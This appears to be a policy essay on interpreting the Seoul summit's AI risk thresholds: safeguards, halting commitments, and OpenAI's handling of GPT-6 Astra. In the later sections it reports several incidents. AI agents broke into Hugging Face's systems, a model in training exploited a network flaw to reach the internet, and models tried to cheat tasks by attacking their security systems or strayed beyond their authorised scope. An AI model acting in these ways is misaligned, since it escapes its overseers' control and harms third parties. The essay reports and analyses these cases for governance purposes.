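Researchers have not agreed on how to structure a risk model, so two teams studying the same danger may produce results that are hard to compare. Jackson and colleagues think the field should expect to use several models side by side, as climate scientists do. Two models with very different estimates of the damage might still both rank one safeguard above another. This would help a company decide where to spend its money, but it would not help a regulator decide whether the risk is above a fixed number.

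Some of these obstacles can be reduced. Trials that measure how much a model helps people can check individual steps of a risk model, and better reporting would make test results easier to use. But there will probably still be no catastrophes to check risk models against. For now, governments could use the derivation to expose their assumptions and to notice thresholds that are badly inconsistent with each other, but not to calculate the right capability threshold with any confidence.

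### Counting safeguards or leaving them out

Whether thresholds are read as capability levels or as levels of risk, the ministers' phrase "without appropriate mitigations" is in tension with their criterion of "implemented safeguards". The simplest answer is to ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model crosses the threshold and consider them afterwards. Otherwise a developer could keep a very dangerous model under the threshold by adding filters, and the threshold could never show that a model needed them.

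The word "appropriate" allows another answer. The ministers mention safeguards "including robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation". A filter that anyone can get past with a clever question is an implemented safeguard but hardly an appropriate mitigation. On this reading, governments would discount weak safeguards, and a model protected only by such a filter would still be over the threshold. This makes the threshold much harder to apply, because someone must judge the safeguards before anyone knows whether the model has crossed it.

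Raman and colleagues recommend setting some thresholds without taking safeguards into account. In early 2025, they considered virtually all safeguards on a model's capabilities unreliable, since users could trick the model or retrain it to undo them. The argument is strongest for models with open weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, where ignoring safeguards would overstate the danger because the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts.

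If the thresholds are levels of risk, it is also unclear what counts as a mitigation. In 1.3 the ministers wanted capabilities considered "in context and without appropriate mitigations". Suppose a company uses a powerful model only internally. If the restricted access is part of the context, the risk may be low because few people can misuse the model. If it is a mitigation, officials must ignore it and assess the model as if the public had access, in which case the risk may be severe. The ministers did not say which they meant. With a capability threshold, officials could largely avoid the problem by testing the model first and asking about access later.

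In a footnote to their commitments, which AGORA reproduces, the companies wrote that thresholds "can be defined using model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" and other relevant factors, alone or together. Most of these factors also appear in the ministers' criteria in 1.2, but the ministers listed them as things to consider when assessing risk, not as ways to define a threshold.

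The companies had less reason to leave safeguards out, because whether they can proceed under their commitments depends on the risk that remains after mitigation. A company could set a threshold based partly on safeguards. For example, it could commit not to release a model with expert knowledge of nerve agents if outside testers can get past its filters within a week. That threshold would come too late for the ministers' purpose, since it applies only after the company has built the filters.

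The footnote allows one company to define its threshold by a capability, another by an estimate of risk and a third by the strength of its filters. This flexibility would make it hard for outsiders to tell which company was the most cautious.

The companies added one condition, that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Raman and colleagues propose a good test of this: whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. Many thresholds would probably fail it. Jackson and colleagues note that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" point to a real danger but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored 12 companies' frameworks against the standards of other high-risk industries, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company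 had kept them. The median score was 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%.

More exact wording would tell evaluators what to look for, but it would not be enough. If a company promised to add safeguards once a model doubled a novice's odds of completing the main steps in making a virus, evaluators would still need a much larger trial than the one with 153 novices, which was too small to detect such an effect reliably.

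## Thresholds as conditions for halting development or release

Even if evaluators could agree that a model had crossed a threshold, somebody would still have to decide what happens next. One answer is that the developer must stop work on the model, or at least not release it. This comes from the company commitments, which, unlike the Statement, include a clause on halting.

### The halting clause in the company commitments

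In paragraph IV of the text that AGORA reproduces, the companies promise to set out what they will do if a model's risks "meet or exceed" a threshold. They will develop and deploy the model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". They will, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

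A company can therefore continue with a model that has a very dangerous capability, provided its safeguards are good enough. If they are not, it must stop until it has better ones. Bengio understood the promise this way in the UK government's release of 21 May, where he welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks "until they can make them safe".

The word "would" gives companies some discretion. Suppose a company finds halfway through training that its model can write new kinds of malicious software, and it needs three months to build filters. It could keep training during those months if it judged that the filters would work, and nobody outside the company would have to agree.

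The promise also covers development, which matters because some dangers don't depend on release. A model that helps criminals does little harm while only its developer can use it, unless someone steals the weights. But a model that tries to escape its developer's control could do harm during training or testing, which a promise not to release it wouldn't prevent.

OpenAI already had a similar rule. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company could deploy a model only if its risk after mitigation was "medium" or below. It could continue developing a model only if that risk was "high" or below, and not "critical". When the companies made their commitments in Seoul, Makanju named this framework as an example of the practices they would spread.

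### Donelan's contrast between companies and countries

In the UK government's closing press release of 22 May, Donelan described the companies' thresholds as points beyond which "they won't release their models", and the countries' thresholds as points "where risks become severe". She did not say what governments would do if a model crossed a threshold.

Her account of the companies' promise was too simple. She left out mitigations, so it sounded as if a company could never release a model that had crossed a threshold. She also mentioned only release, although the companies had promised to stop development too if necessary.

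Donelan's contrast is still good evidence of how the UK, one of the two host governments, understood the Statement. She had just led the ministers' meeting and had every reason to make its result sound impressive, so if she had thought that governments would decide when companies must stop, she would probably have said so. But she drew the contrast in a UK press release, and the other signatories had not agreed to her wording.

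### Why the ministers' thresholds might imply halting

The ministers wrote about risks that would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", which leaves open what should happen when no such mitigations exist. Suppose a model can guide a terrorist through making a nerve agent, and every known safeguard fails. The risk then remains severe, and a government that had called it severe could hardly say that the developer may sell the model. On this view, the ministers didn't need a clause about halting, because stopping is the only response left when mitigation fails.

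Stopping development or release might itself count as a mitigation. Jackson and colleagues include pauses in deployment among the "mandatory mitigation actions" that companies' thresholds are supposed to trigger. If a pause is the only mitigation that works for a model, it is also the only "appropriate" one. This argument rests only on the ministers' wording and gives a government a good reason to stop such a model, but it doesn't show that any government promised to do so.

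Another argument starts from the weapons treaties that the ministers cited. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its parties from keeping a stockpile of nerve gas, however securely they store it. If governments ban the weapon outright, they might also be expected to ban an AI system that helps terrorists make it.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines takes this approach to AI. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which began at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its launch press release urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Bengio, Hendrycks, Hadfield and Yi Zeng, who all welcomed the company commitments in 2024. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Z.ai, the Chinese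 developer that joined the company commitments as Zhipu.ai.

The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on whatever is too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". It doesn't endorse a particular list, but some of its examples are similar to the ministers'. One would prohibit companies from deploying AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction. Another would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

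The campaigners argue that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They note that states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Great powers might refuse to join a treaty on AI, but the campaigners point out that smaller states and civil society produced the Mine Ban Treaty without them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that some harms could be irreversible. Irreversibility is the best reason to prohibit something in advance, since nobody could improve the safeguards after the first failure.

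The campaign's industry precedents are weaker than its treaty precedents because they are conditional. OpenAI's rule on halting development at the critical cyber level, which the campaign presents as a red line already in operation, applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The campaign also cites a passage from the company commitments that includes the condition "unless adequately mitigated".

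### Why they probably do not

The ministers' threshold concerns the risk a model would pose without mitigations, so the obvious next step for a model that crosses it is to add some. The ministers can't have meant that crossing the threshold is itself a reason to stop, because a developer would then have to abandon a model that was safe in use just because it would be unsafe with its protections removed.

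A duty to stop only when mitigation fails is harder to dismiss because it is consistent with the ministers' wording. The companies had published a clause setting out exactly this duty the day before, but the ministers didn't adopt it or anything like it.

The comparison with weapons treaties is also limited, because the treaties ban weapons and hostile purposes but allow peaceful work with the same materials. A laboratory may, for example, grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine. A general-purpose model with extensive biological knowledge is more like the laboratory than the weapon, so the closest equivalent to the treaties would be rules about who may use it and for what. The case for a ban is stronger for AI that copies itself without permission, because it is hard to think of a legitimate use for that.

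Many signatories would probably have refused a duty to halt development or release, though this is an inference. The ministers agreed only to "plan" to identify thresholds, and a government wary of promising to identify thresholds is unlikely to promise to enforce them. Kenya or Chile could have accepted such a duty with little difficulty, but the United States, France, Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates all had companies that might have had to obey it. A statement without those governments would have had little effect on frontier AI.

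Days after the Global Call began, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. He served a different president from the one in office during the Seoul summit, so his statement is weak evidence of what American officials would have accepted in 2024. It does suggest that a duty to stop might not have lasted.

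### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

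Anthropic's doubts about when a model crosses a threshold also make it harder to apply a promise to stop there. According to the argument from competition, the technology still advances when a careful developer stops alone. The developer's customers and researchers can move to a rival with weaker safeguards, and the world may end up less safe than if the developer had continued.

This is a serious argument, but accepting it removes most of the pledge. Leading developers are often close competitors, so the exception will usually apply, and it will apply when the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Every company can also make the same argument about the others. The Global Call for AI Red Lines instead responds to competition by proposing a treaty that binds all developers, so that none can gain by moving to a country with looser rules.

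Paragraph IV of the company commitments contains no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Anthropic could answer that the companies' right to revise their approaches covers "paragraphs I-VIII", which, read literally, includes paragraph IV. But if a company can drop its promise to halt by announcing that it has done so, the promise does little to constrain it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a narrower exception for competition, allowing the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

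Voluntary pauses continued after Anthropic's change, which the AI publication Transformer had covered under the headline "The end of voluntary pauses". In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI stopped work several times that year.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's rule on halting

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of what a company does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI had a written rule about halting at its cyberattack threshold, and Astra was the first model it placed at that level. However, OpenAI set the threshold itself, without a government, and cyberattack is not among the ministers' examples.

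Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while development continues. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework no longer requires a model to score "medium" or below after mitigation to be released, so the release decision depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient.

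On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it acted as an agent, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when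 the browser opened a web page.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in 12, but OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

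OpenAI began a restricted release on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that the safeguards could slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on timing. By the time it formally rated Astra Critical, it had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra was therefore never officially both Critical and under-protected, so the duty to halt never clearly took effect. This may be innocent, since the company needed time to finish its tests and had restricted work on Astra in the meantime. But a company that chooses the date of the rating can delay it until the safeguards are ready. The framework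 also calls for additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI *forecasts* will reach Critical, so a strict reader could argue that the duty began by 7 August.

It is also hard to tell what standard the safeguards met. OpenAI wrote that they must "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model, but it didn't specify what would count as sufficient for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already called it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have been Critical, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future step.

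OpenAI's conduct fits paragraph IV well, because the company found a dangerous capability, added mitigations, judged the remaining risk itself and went ahead with the release. But OpenAI began releasing the model two days after announcing that the model had crossed the company's highest threshold, which doesn't fit Donelan's description.

### Accidents and thresholds as reasons to stop

OpenAI stopped or delayed much other work in 2026, often because something had gone wrong. During a cyber test in July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though Astra was not involved.

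| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Signs that Astra might be at the Critical level |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The break-in and the signs about Astra |
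| September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | A model in training got past a network barrier |
| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards |

Only OpenAI's 7 August pause can be traced to a threshold alone. These pauses were burdensome. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the stricter security.

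The September halt began after a model exploited a flaw in how the training system looked up internet addresses and gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The length of the halt comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. The episode resembles the ministers' second example, a model that evades human oversight, much more than it resembles a crossed cyber threshold.

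The same may be true of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of these cases, OpenAI's decision to withhold the model comes closest to the extreme case in paragraph IV, although the company presented the decision as a delay.

OpenAI has since moved towards more frequent checks. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has introduced safety cases. According to IT之家, it can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. With these reviews, OpenAI could hold back a model for poor behaviour even if its capabilities had not crossed any threshold.

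Outsiders are also starting to examine these decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has since agreed to give four independent evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its models and internal systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training the company paused in the summer. The evaluators can report what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop.

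## Where the readings give different answers, and what the record shows

The same model can be over a threshold on one reading and under it on another. As an example with invented figures, suppose a model can meaningfully help someone carry out a chemical attack. If anyone could use it and it had no safeguards, it would raise the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 0.10% to 0.15%, or roughly one extra attack every 2,000 years. A government has decided that the risk is severe once a model adds more than 0.02 points, or about one extra attack every 5,000 years.

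These numbers look small because they cover only one model and one kind of attack. Koessler and colleagues use a similar figure in an example where a company releases a system and accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

### One model, three kinds of release

The developer could release the model in any of these ways:

- **Case A, open access with safeguards:** Anyone can use the model on the developer's computers. Filters and monitoring remove 90% of the added risk, which leaves 0.005 points.
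- **Case B, vetted laboratories:** Only laboratories that the developer has checked can use the model. Even without filters it adds only 0.01 points, because few of the people with access would want to attack anyone.
- **Case C, public weights:** Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so the full 0.05 points remain.

For the halting reading, suppose the developer has promised not to release a model if the remaining risk is above 0.02 points. This is the developer's own threshold for intolerable risk. It need not match the government's threshold for severe risk, but using the same number for both makes the readings easier to compare.

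| Release | Capability reading | Risk reading, without mitigations | Halting reading, after mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open access with safeguards | Over the threshold | Over (0.05) | Release allowed (0.005) |
| B: vetted laboratories | Over the threshold | Under (0.01) if limited access is context, over (0.05) if it is a mitigation | Release allowed (0.01) |
| C: public weights | Over the threshold | Over (0.05) | Release not allowed (0.05) |

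Under the capability reading, the model is over the threshold in all three releases. Officials can conclude from this that the model needs attention, but not which release is dangerous. A strict red line on the same capability would forbid all three releases, including the one to laboratories.

Under the halting reading, the problem is the public release of the weights. The developer would still not have to abandon the model, because it could keep the weights private and choose one of the other release options.

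Whether open access is acceptable depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. They have to remove at least 60% of the added risk to bring it down to 0.02 points. If they removed only 50%, 0.025 points would remain and the developer would have to hold the model back. A new way past the filters could therefore suddenly make an acceptable release unacceptable, and the developer might not find out for weeks.

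*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) expresses more confidence in the halting promise, calling it "a strong pre-commitment" that puts the prevention of emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But it also reports that eight of the 20 companies had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. If one of those eight decided to publish the weights of a dangerous model, outsiders would have no threshold to hold it to.

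### Is limited access context or mitigation?

The risk reading gives two answers for the vetted laboratories because the ministers did not make clear whether limited access counts as part of a model's context, which officials should consider, or as a mitigation, which they should leave out.

Paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit statement gives some support for treating restricted access as "context". The ministers list "deployment contexts" and "reach" separately from "implemented safeguards", and a model that only a few laboratories can use has little reach. However, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) counts access restrictions as mitigations, along with fine-tuning and security controls. Developers tend to see them the same way, since a company that turns customers away for safety reasons is taking a precaution.

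Treating access as context has the awkward result that a model can cross the threshold without being changed. If the developer starts with 50 laboratories, then admits 5,000, and then opens the model to the public, the model crosses the threshold at some point. Officials would have to repeat their assessment each time the developer let more people in. If a thief published the weights, the laboratory release could become Case C before officials had begun to reassess it.

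If limiting access counts as a mitigation, the model is over the threshold from the start, and the limit is why the developer may proceed. This reading seems closer to the purpose of the ministers' wording, since otherwise a dangerous model could appear to need no precautions only because its developer had already taken one. But officials would have to examine some models that never leave a handful of laboratories, using a risk estimate for a public release that nobody intends.

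The halting reading avoids the problem because it concerns the risk that remains after all the measures that reduce it. A company applying its own threshold can count the limit on access under either name.

### How officials used the word after Seoul

Governments had almost nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits to settle such differences. Much of the public work on thresholds in that time was done through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy. It opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024 and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October.

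The OECD's notice, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, defined thresholds broadly as values that "trigger a response, action, or escalation", a definition taken from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such thresholds could help show when a system posed unacceptable risks, or risks that called for more scrutiny and mitigation. The response they triggered could therefore be a ban, an inspection or a new filter.

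In one of its six consultation questions, the OECD asked what requirements governments should impose on systems that exceed a threshold, which suggests that the ministers had not settled this in Seoul. But the OECD also wrote in the notice that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds, associated evaluation criteria, and mitigation approaches". That merges the two Seoul texts, since only the companies had promised to set thresholds.

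The consultation had 45 participants, including specialists such as Bengio. Schuett and colleagues report that the most common suggestion for systems over a threshold was continuous monitoring and testing, which 15 participants proposed. Thirteen wanted rules on accountability and liability, ten wanted detailed mitigation measures, and five wanted outside evaluation through licensing or certification. A general duty to halt development was not among the main suggestions.

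Participants also disagreed about what to measure. Nineteen favoured thresholds that combine capabilities with adequate mitigations, 14 mentioned the deployment context and the number of users, and 13 discussed the probability and severity of harm. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". A threshold based on context would treat the laboratory release and the public weights differently without anyone first having to decide whether limited access is a mitigation.

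In November 2024 the OECD's expert group on the future of AI discussed the early results. According to the OECD's summary of the meeting (OECD, 2024), some participants questioned whether thresholds were always the right tool. They thought a threshold made sense where risk rises sharply beyond a certain point, and gave speed limits as an example. Others wanted to separate the amount of risk society will tolerate, which is a value judgement, from the amount a system actually poses, which evidence can help establish. In the invented example, the 0.02 is the risk the government chose to tolerate, and the 0.05 is an estimate of the risk the system poses.

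British officials had not settled the matter either. That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute held a conference near San Francisco on the companies' safety frameworks. In its call for papers, the institute asked whether thresholds should "focus exclusively on model capabilities or also take other factors into account", and who should set them. These questions concerned the companies' thresholds for intolerable risk, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials understood the ministers' plan. Still, the institute belonged to one of the governments that had hosted the Seoul summit, and it regarded both questions as open six months later.

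### The session near Paris

The institute and the OECD continued the discussion on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, in a two-hour session at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The session was an official side event. (The institute was still called the AI Safety Institute and changed its name a week later.) The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), mentions the "ambition to identify thresholds" that the ministers had agreed in Seoul.

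After a presentation of the OECD's survey, one panel discussed whether thresholds were useful. Its members included a nuclear safety official from the OECD, an aerospace professor and a specialist from the EU's AI Office. On a second panel, speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the British institute and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discussed how to set thresholds in practice. No minister was on the programme, and nothing in it suggests that the speakers were there to negotiate for their governments.

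The later account, the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, reports that participants agreed on some points. They thought thresholds were useful when someone could check whether a model had crossed them. They noticed that developers mostly chose the same dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI) and warned against groupthink. They also pointed out that an exact probability can hide the value judgement behind it. A figure such as 0.02 looks like a measurement, but someone had to decide how many deaths were worth risking.

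The account ends with a list of open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" The organisers of a session on thresholds were therefore still asking what thresholds were for just before the ministers' proposals were due.

### A threshold as a trigger for mitigation

The OECD's programme for the session nevertheless gives a partial answer by defining thresholds as "predefined points at which additional mitigations are required", and the later OECD account describes them in nearly the same way. On this fourth reading, a developer whose model crosses a threshold has to add safeguards but does not have to stop unless some other rule requires it.

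The definition does not specify what to measure. A government could require safeguards when a model gains a certain capability or when its estimated risk reaches a certain level. The mitigation reading is therefore compatible with either the capability reading or the risk reading. It conflicts instead with the halting reading.

This reading fits W3 fairly well, since the natural response to a risk that is severe without mitigations is to provide mitigations. In 1.4 the ministers also wanted to work with developers on "appropriate safeguards". The reading would explain why the ministers did not copy the companies' promise to halt, and it agrees with Donelan's contrast between companies and countries in the UK government's closing press release.

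Mitigation is the most natural use of a threshold, but this is an inference, because the ministers attached no consequence to crossing one. A government could also use a threshold to choose which models its safety institute should test, or which developers must report to a regulator.

Some readers have inferred more than this. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the next step agreed in Seoul was for states to define thresholds and "agree on appropriate responses" to them. The paper then quotes the sentence from W3 in full, but that sentence does not mention responses.

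The word "additional" is also ambiguous. In Case A, safeguards have already cut the added risk to a quarter of the government's limit. The model is still over the threshold because the ministers' wording does not count safeguards, so the OECD's definition, read literally, would require even more of them. It makes more sense to read "additional" as more than a less dangerous model would need. The developer in Case A would then already have done enough.

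The reading no longer helps when a model's weights are public. The model plainly needs mitigations, but users can remove any that the developer adds. The government would then need a further rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights, and neither OECD definition includes one.

The OECD accounts are also not independent evidence of what the ministers meant. In June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, Koessler and colleagues described thresholds as "predefined values above which additional safety measures are deemed necessary". The OECD's survey cites that paper for its definition, and Jonas Schuett worked on both. The shared wording probably spread among a small group of researchers and officials after the summit. Koessler and colleagues also summarised the Seoul texts as concerning thresholds "above which risk would be unacceptable", which is closer to the companies' "intolerable" than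 to the ministers' "severe".

### What the surveyed experts wanted

The OECD ran its expert survey alongside the consultation, from mid-September to mid-October 2024, and published the results in August 2025. It invited 268 members of its own network of AI experts and 111 outside researchers. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any of them.

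Schuett and colleagues told participants at the start that a threshold is a "predefined point above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". They used "risk threshold" and "red line" in their strict senses. They defined a capability threshold by "model capabilities and adequate mitigations", but warned that not everyone includes mitigations in that definition. The difference would change the first column of the table above, because if adequate mitigations are part of the threshold, the open release with safeguards could satisfy it, but the same model with public weights could not.

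The experts most strongly rejected the statement that companies alone should set thresholds, which scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98. Leaving the job to companies for now and to governments eventually scored −1.03, and leaving it to governments alone scored −0.42. A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. W3 is somewhat similar to the panel because the ministers named outside partners, but they kept the task for themselves.

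More surprisingly, the experts were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting the outer limits while companies set individual thresholds within them, which is close to the division of labour some supporters of the Seoul texts have in mind. The survey does not show whether the neutral respondents disliked sharing the work or only thought two parties were too few.

On what should follow when a model crosses a threshold, the answers depended a good deal on the wording:

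| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should determine whether more mitigations are warranted | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to withdraw or shut down a deployed system | 0.71 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they cannot mitigate adequately | 0.83 |
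| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

Using capability thresholds to decide on pauses was one of the most divisive of the 98 ideas in the survey. Its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers were, was the second highest at 0.958, and 21.7% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The disagreement was still moderate, because a standard deviation of about one means that answers typically lay around one step from the average, for example at "neither" or "strongly agree" when the average was "somewhat agree".

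Support for pausing was higher when the statement specified that mitigation had failed (0.83 versus 0.50). One would expect this from people who see a threshold first as a reason to add safeguards and only then as a reason to stop, as in the companies' commitments. But the two statements differ in other ways, and Schuett and colleagues did not test whether the gap could be due to chance.

The experts were more cautious about rules based on risk estimates. They strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). On average, they were neutral (0.00) about whether the estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule, such as one forbidding deployment above the threshold. In the invented example, most of them would probably want the developer to look more closely at a model that adds 0.05 points, but they would not agree on whether that number should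 determine the developer's decision.

The survey also bears somewhat on Case C, where the weights are public. Respondents from the private sector tended to oppose separate thresholds for models with open weights (−0.42), while the others tended to favour them (0.52). Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked in private companies, so the comparison rests on few people. If the difference holds more widely, companies and governments would disagree most about the release with the greatest invented risk.

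There was broad agreement that nobody yet knows which mitigations are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). This makes the ministers' phrase "appropriate mitigations" hard to apply on every reading except the plain capability one, because officials who don't know which safeguards are appropriate can't tell when a developer has done enough to continue.

Schuett and colleagues write that their findings on capability thresholds "align with the Ministerial Statement". This is true of the finding on mitigations, but it does not seem to apply to withdrawing systems or pausing development, since the ministers mentioned neither.

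The survey can't show what the ministers meant, because it had no question about that. It is also weak evidence for the mitigation reading. The organisers first told participants that a threshold is a point where more mitigations are necessary, then asked them whether capability thresholds should show when more mitigations are warranted, so their strong agreement was to be expected.

The survey also has limits. Only 116 people completed it, and 31% of those who gave their location lived in the United States. Participants did not have to say whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were. Four respondents thought the design was unsuited to capturing different views. Schuett and colleagues call the results "suggestive rather than authoritative", which seems right.

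### Whether governments agreed a proposal

There is no record that governments agreed on a proposal for thresholds before the Paris summit, and they do not appear to have agreed on one since. Raman and colleagues report that in January 2025 The Future Society and its partners were still asking the summit for concrete thresholds. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that nobody had published a "single authoritative and universally accepted set" of the thresholds the ministers had planned. Officials may have written unpublished drafts. Governments did not visibly achieve their ambition, but the lack of a published proposal is little evidence of what they originally meant, because they could have failed to agree on a list of capabilities just as easily as on a level of risk.
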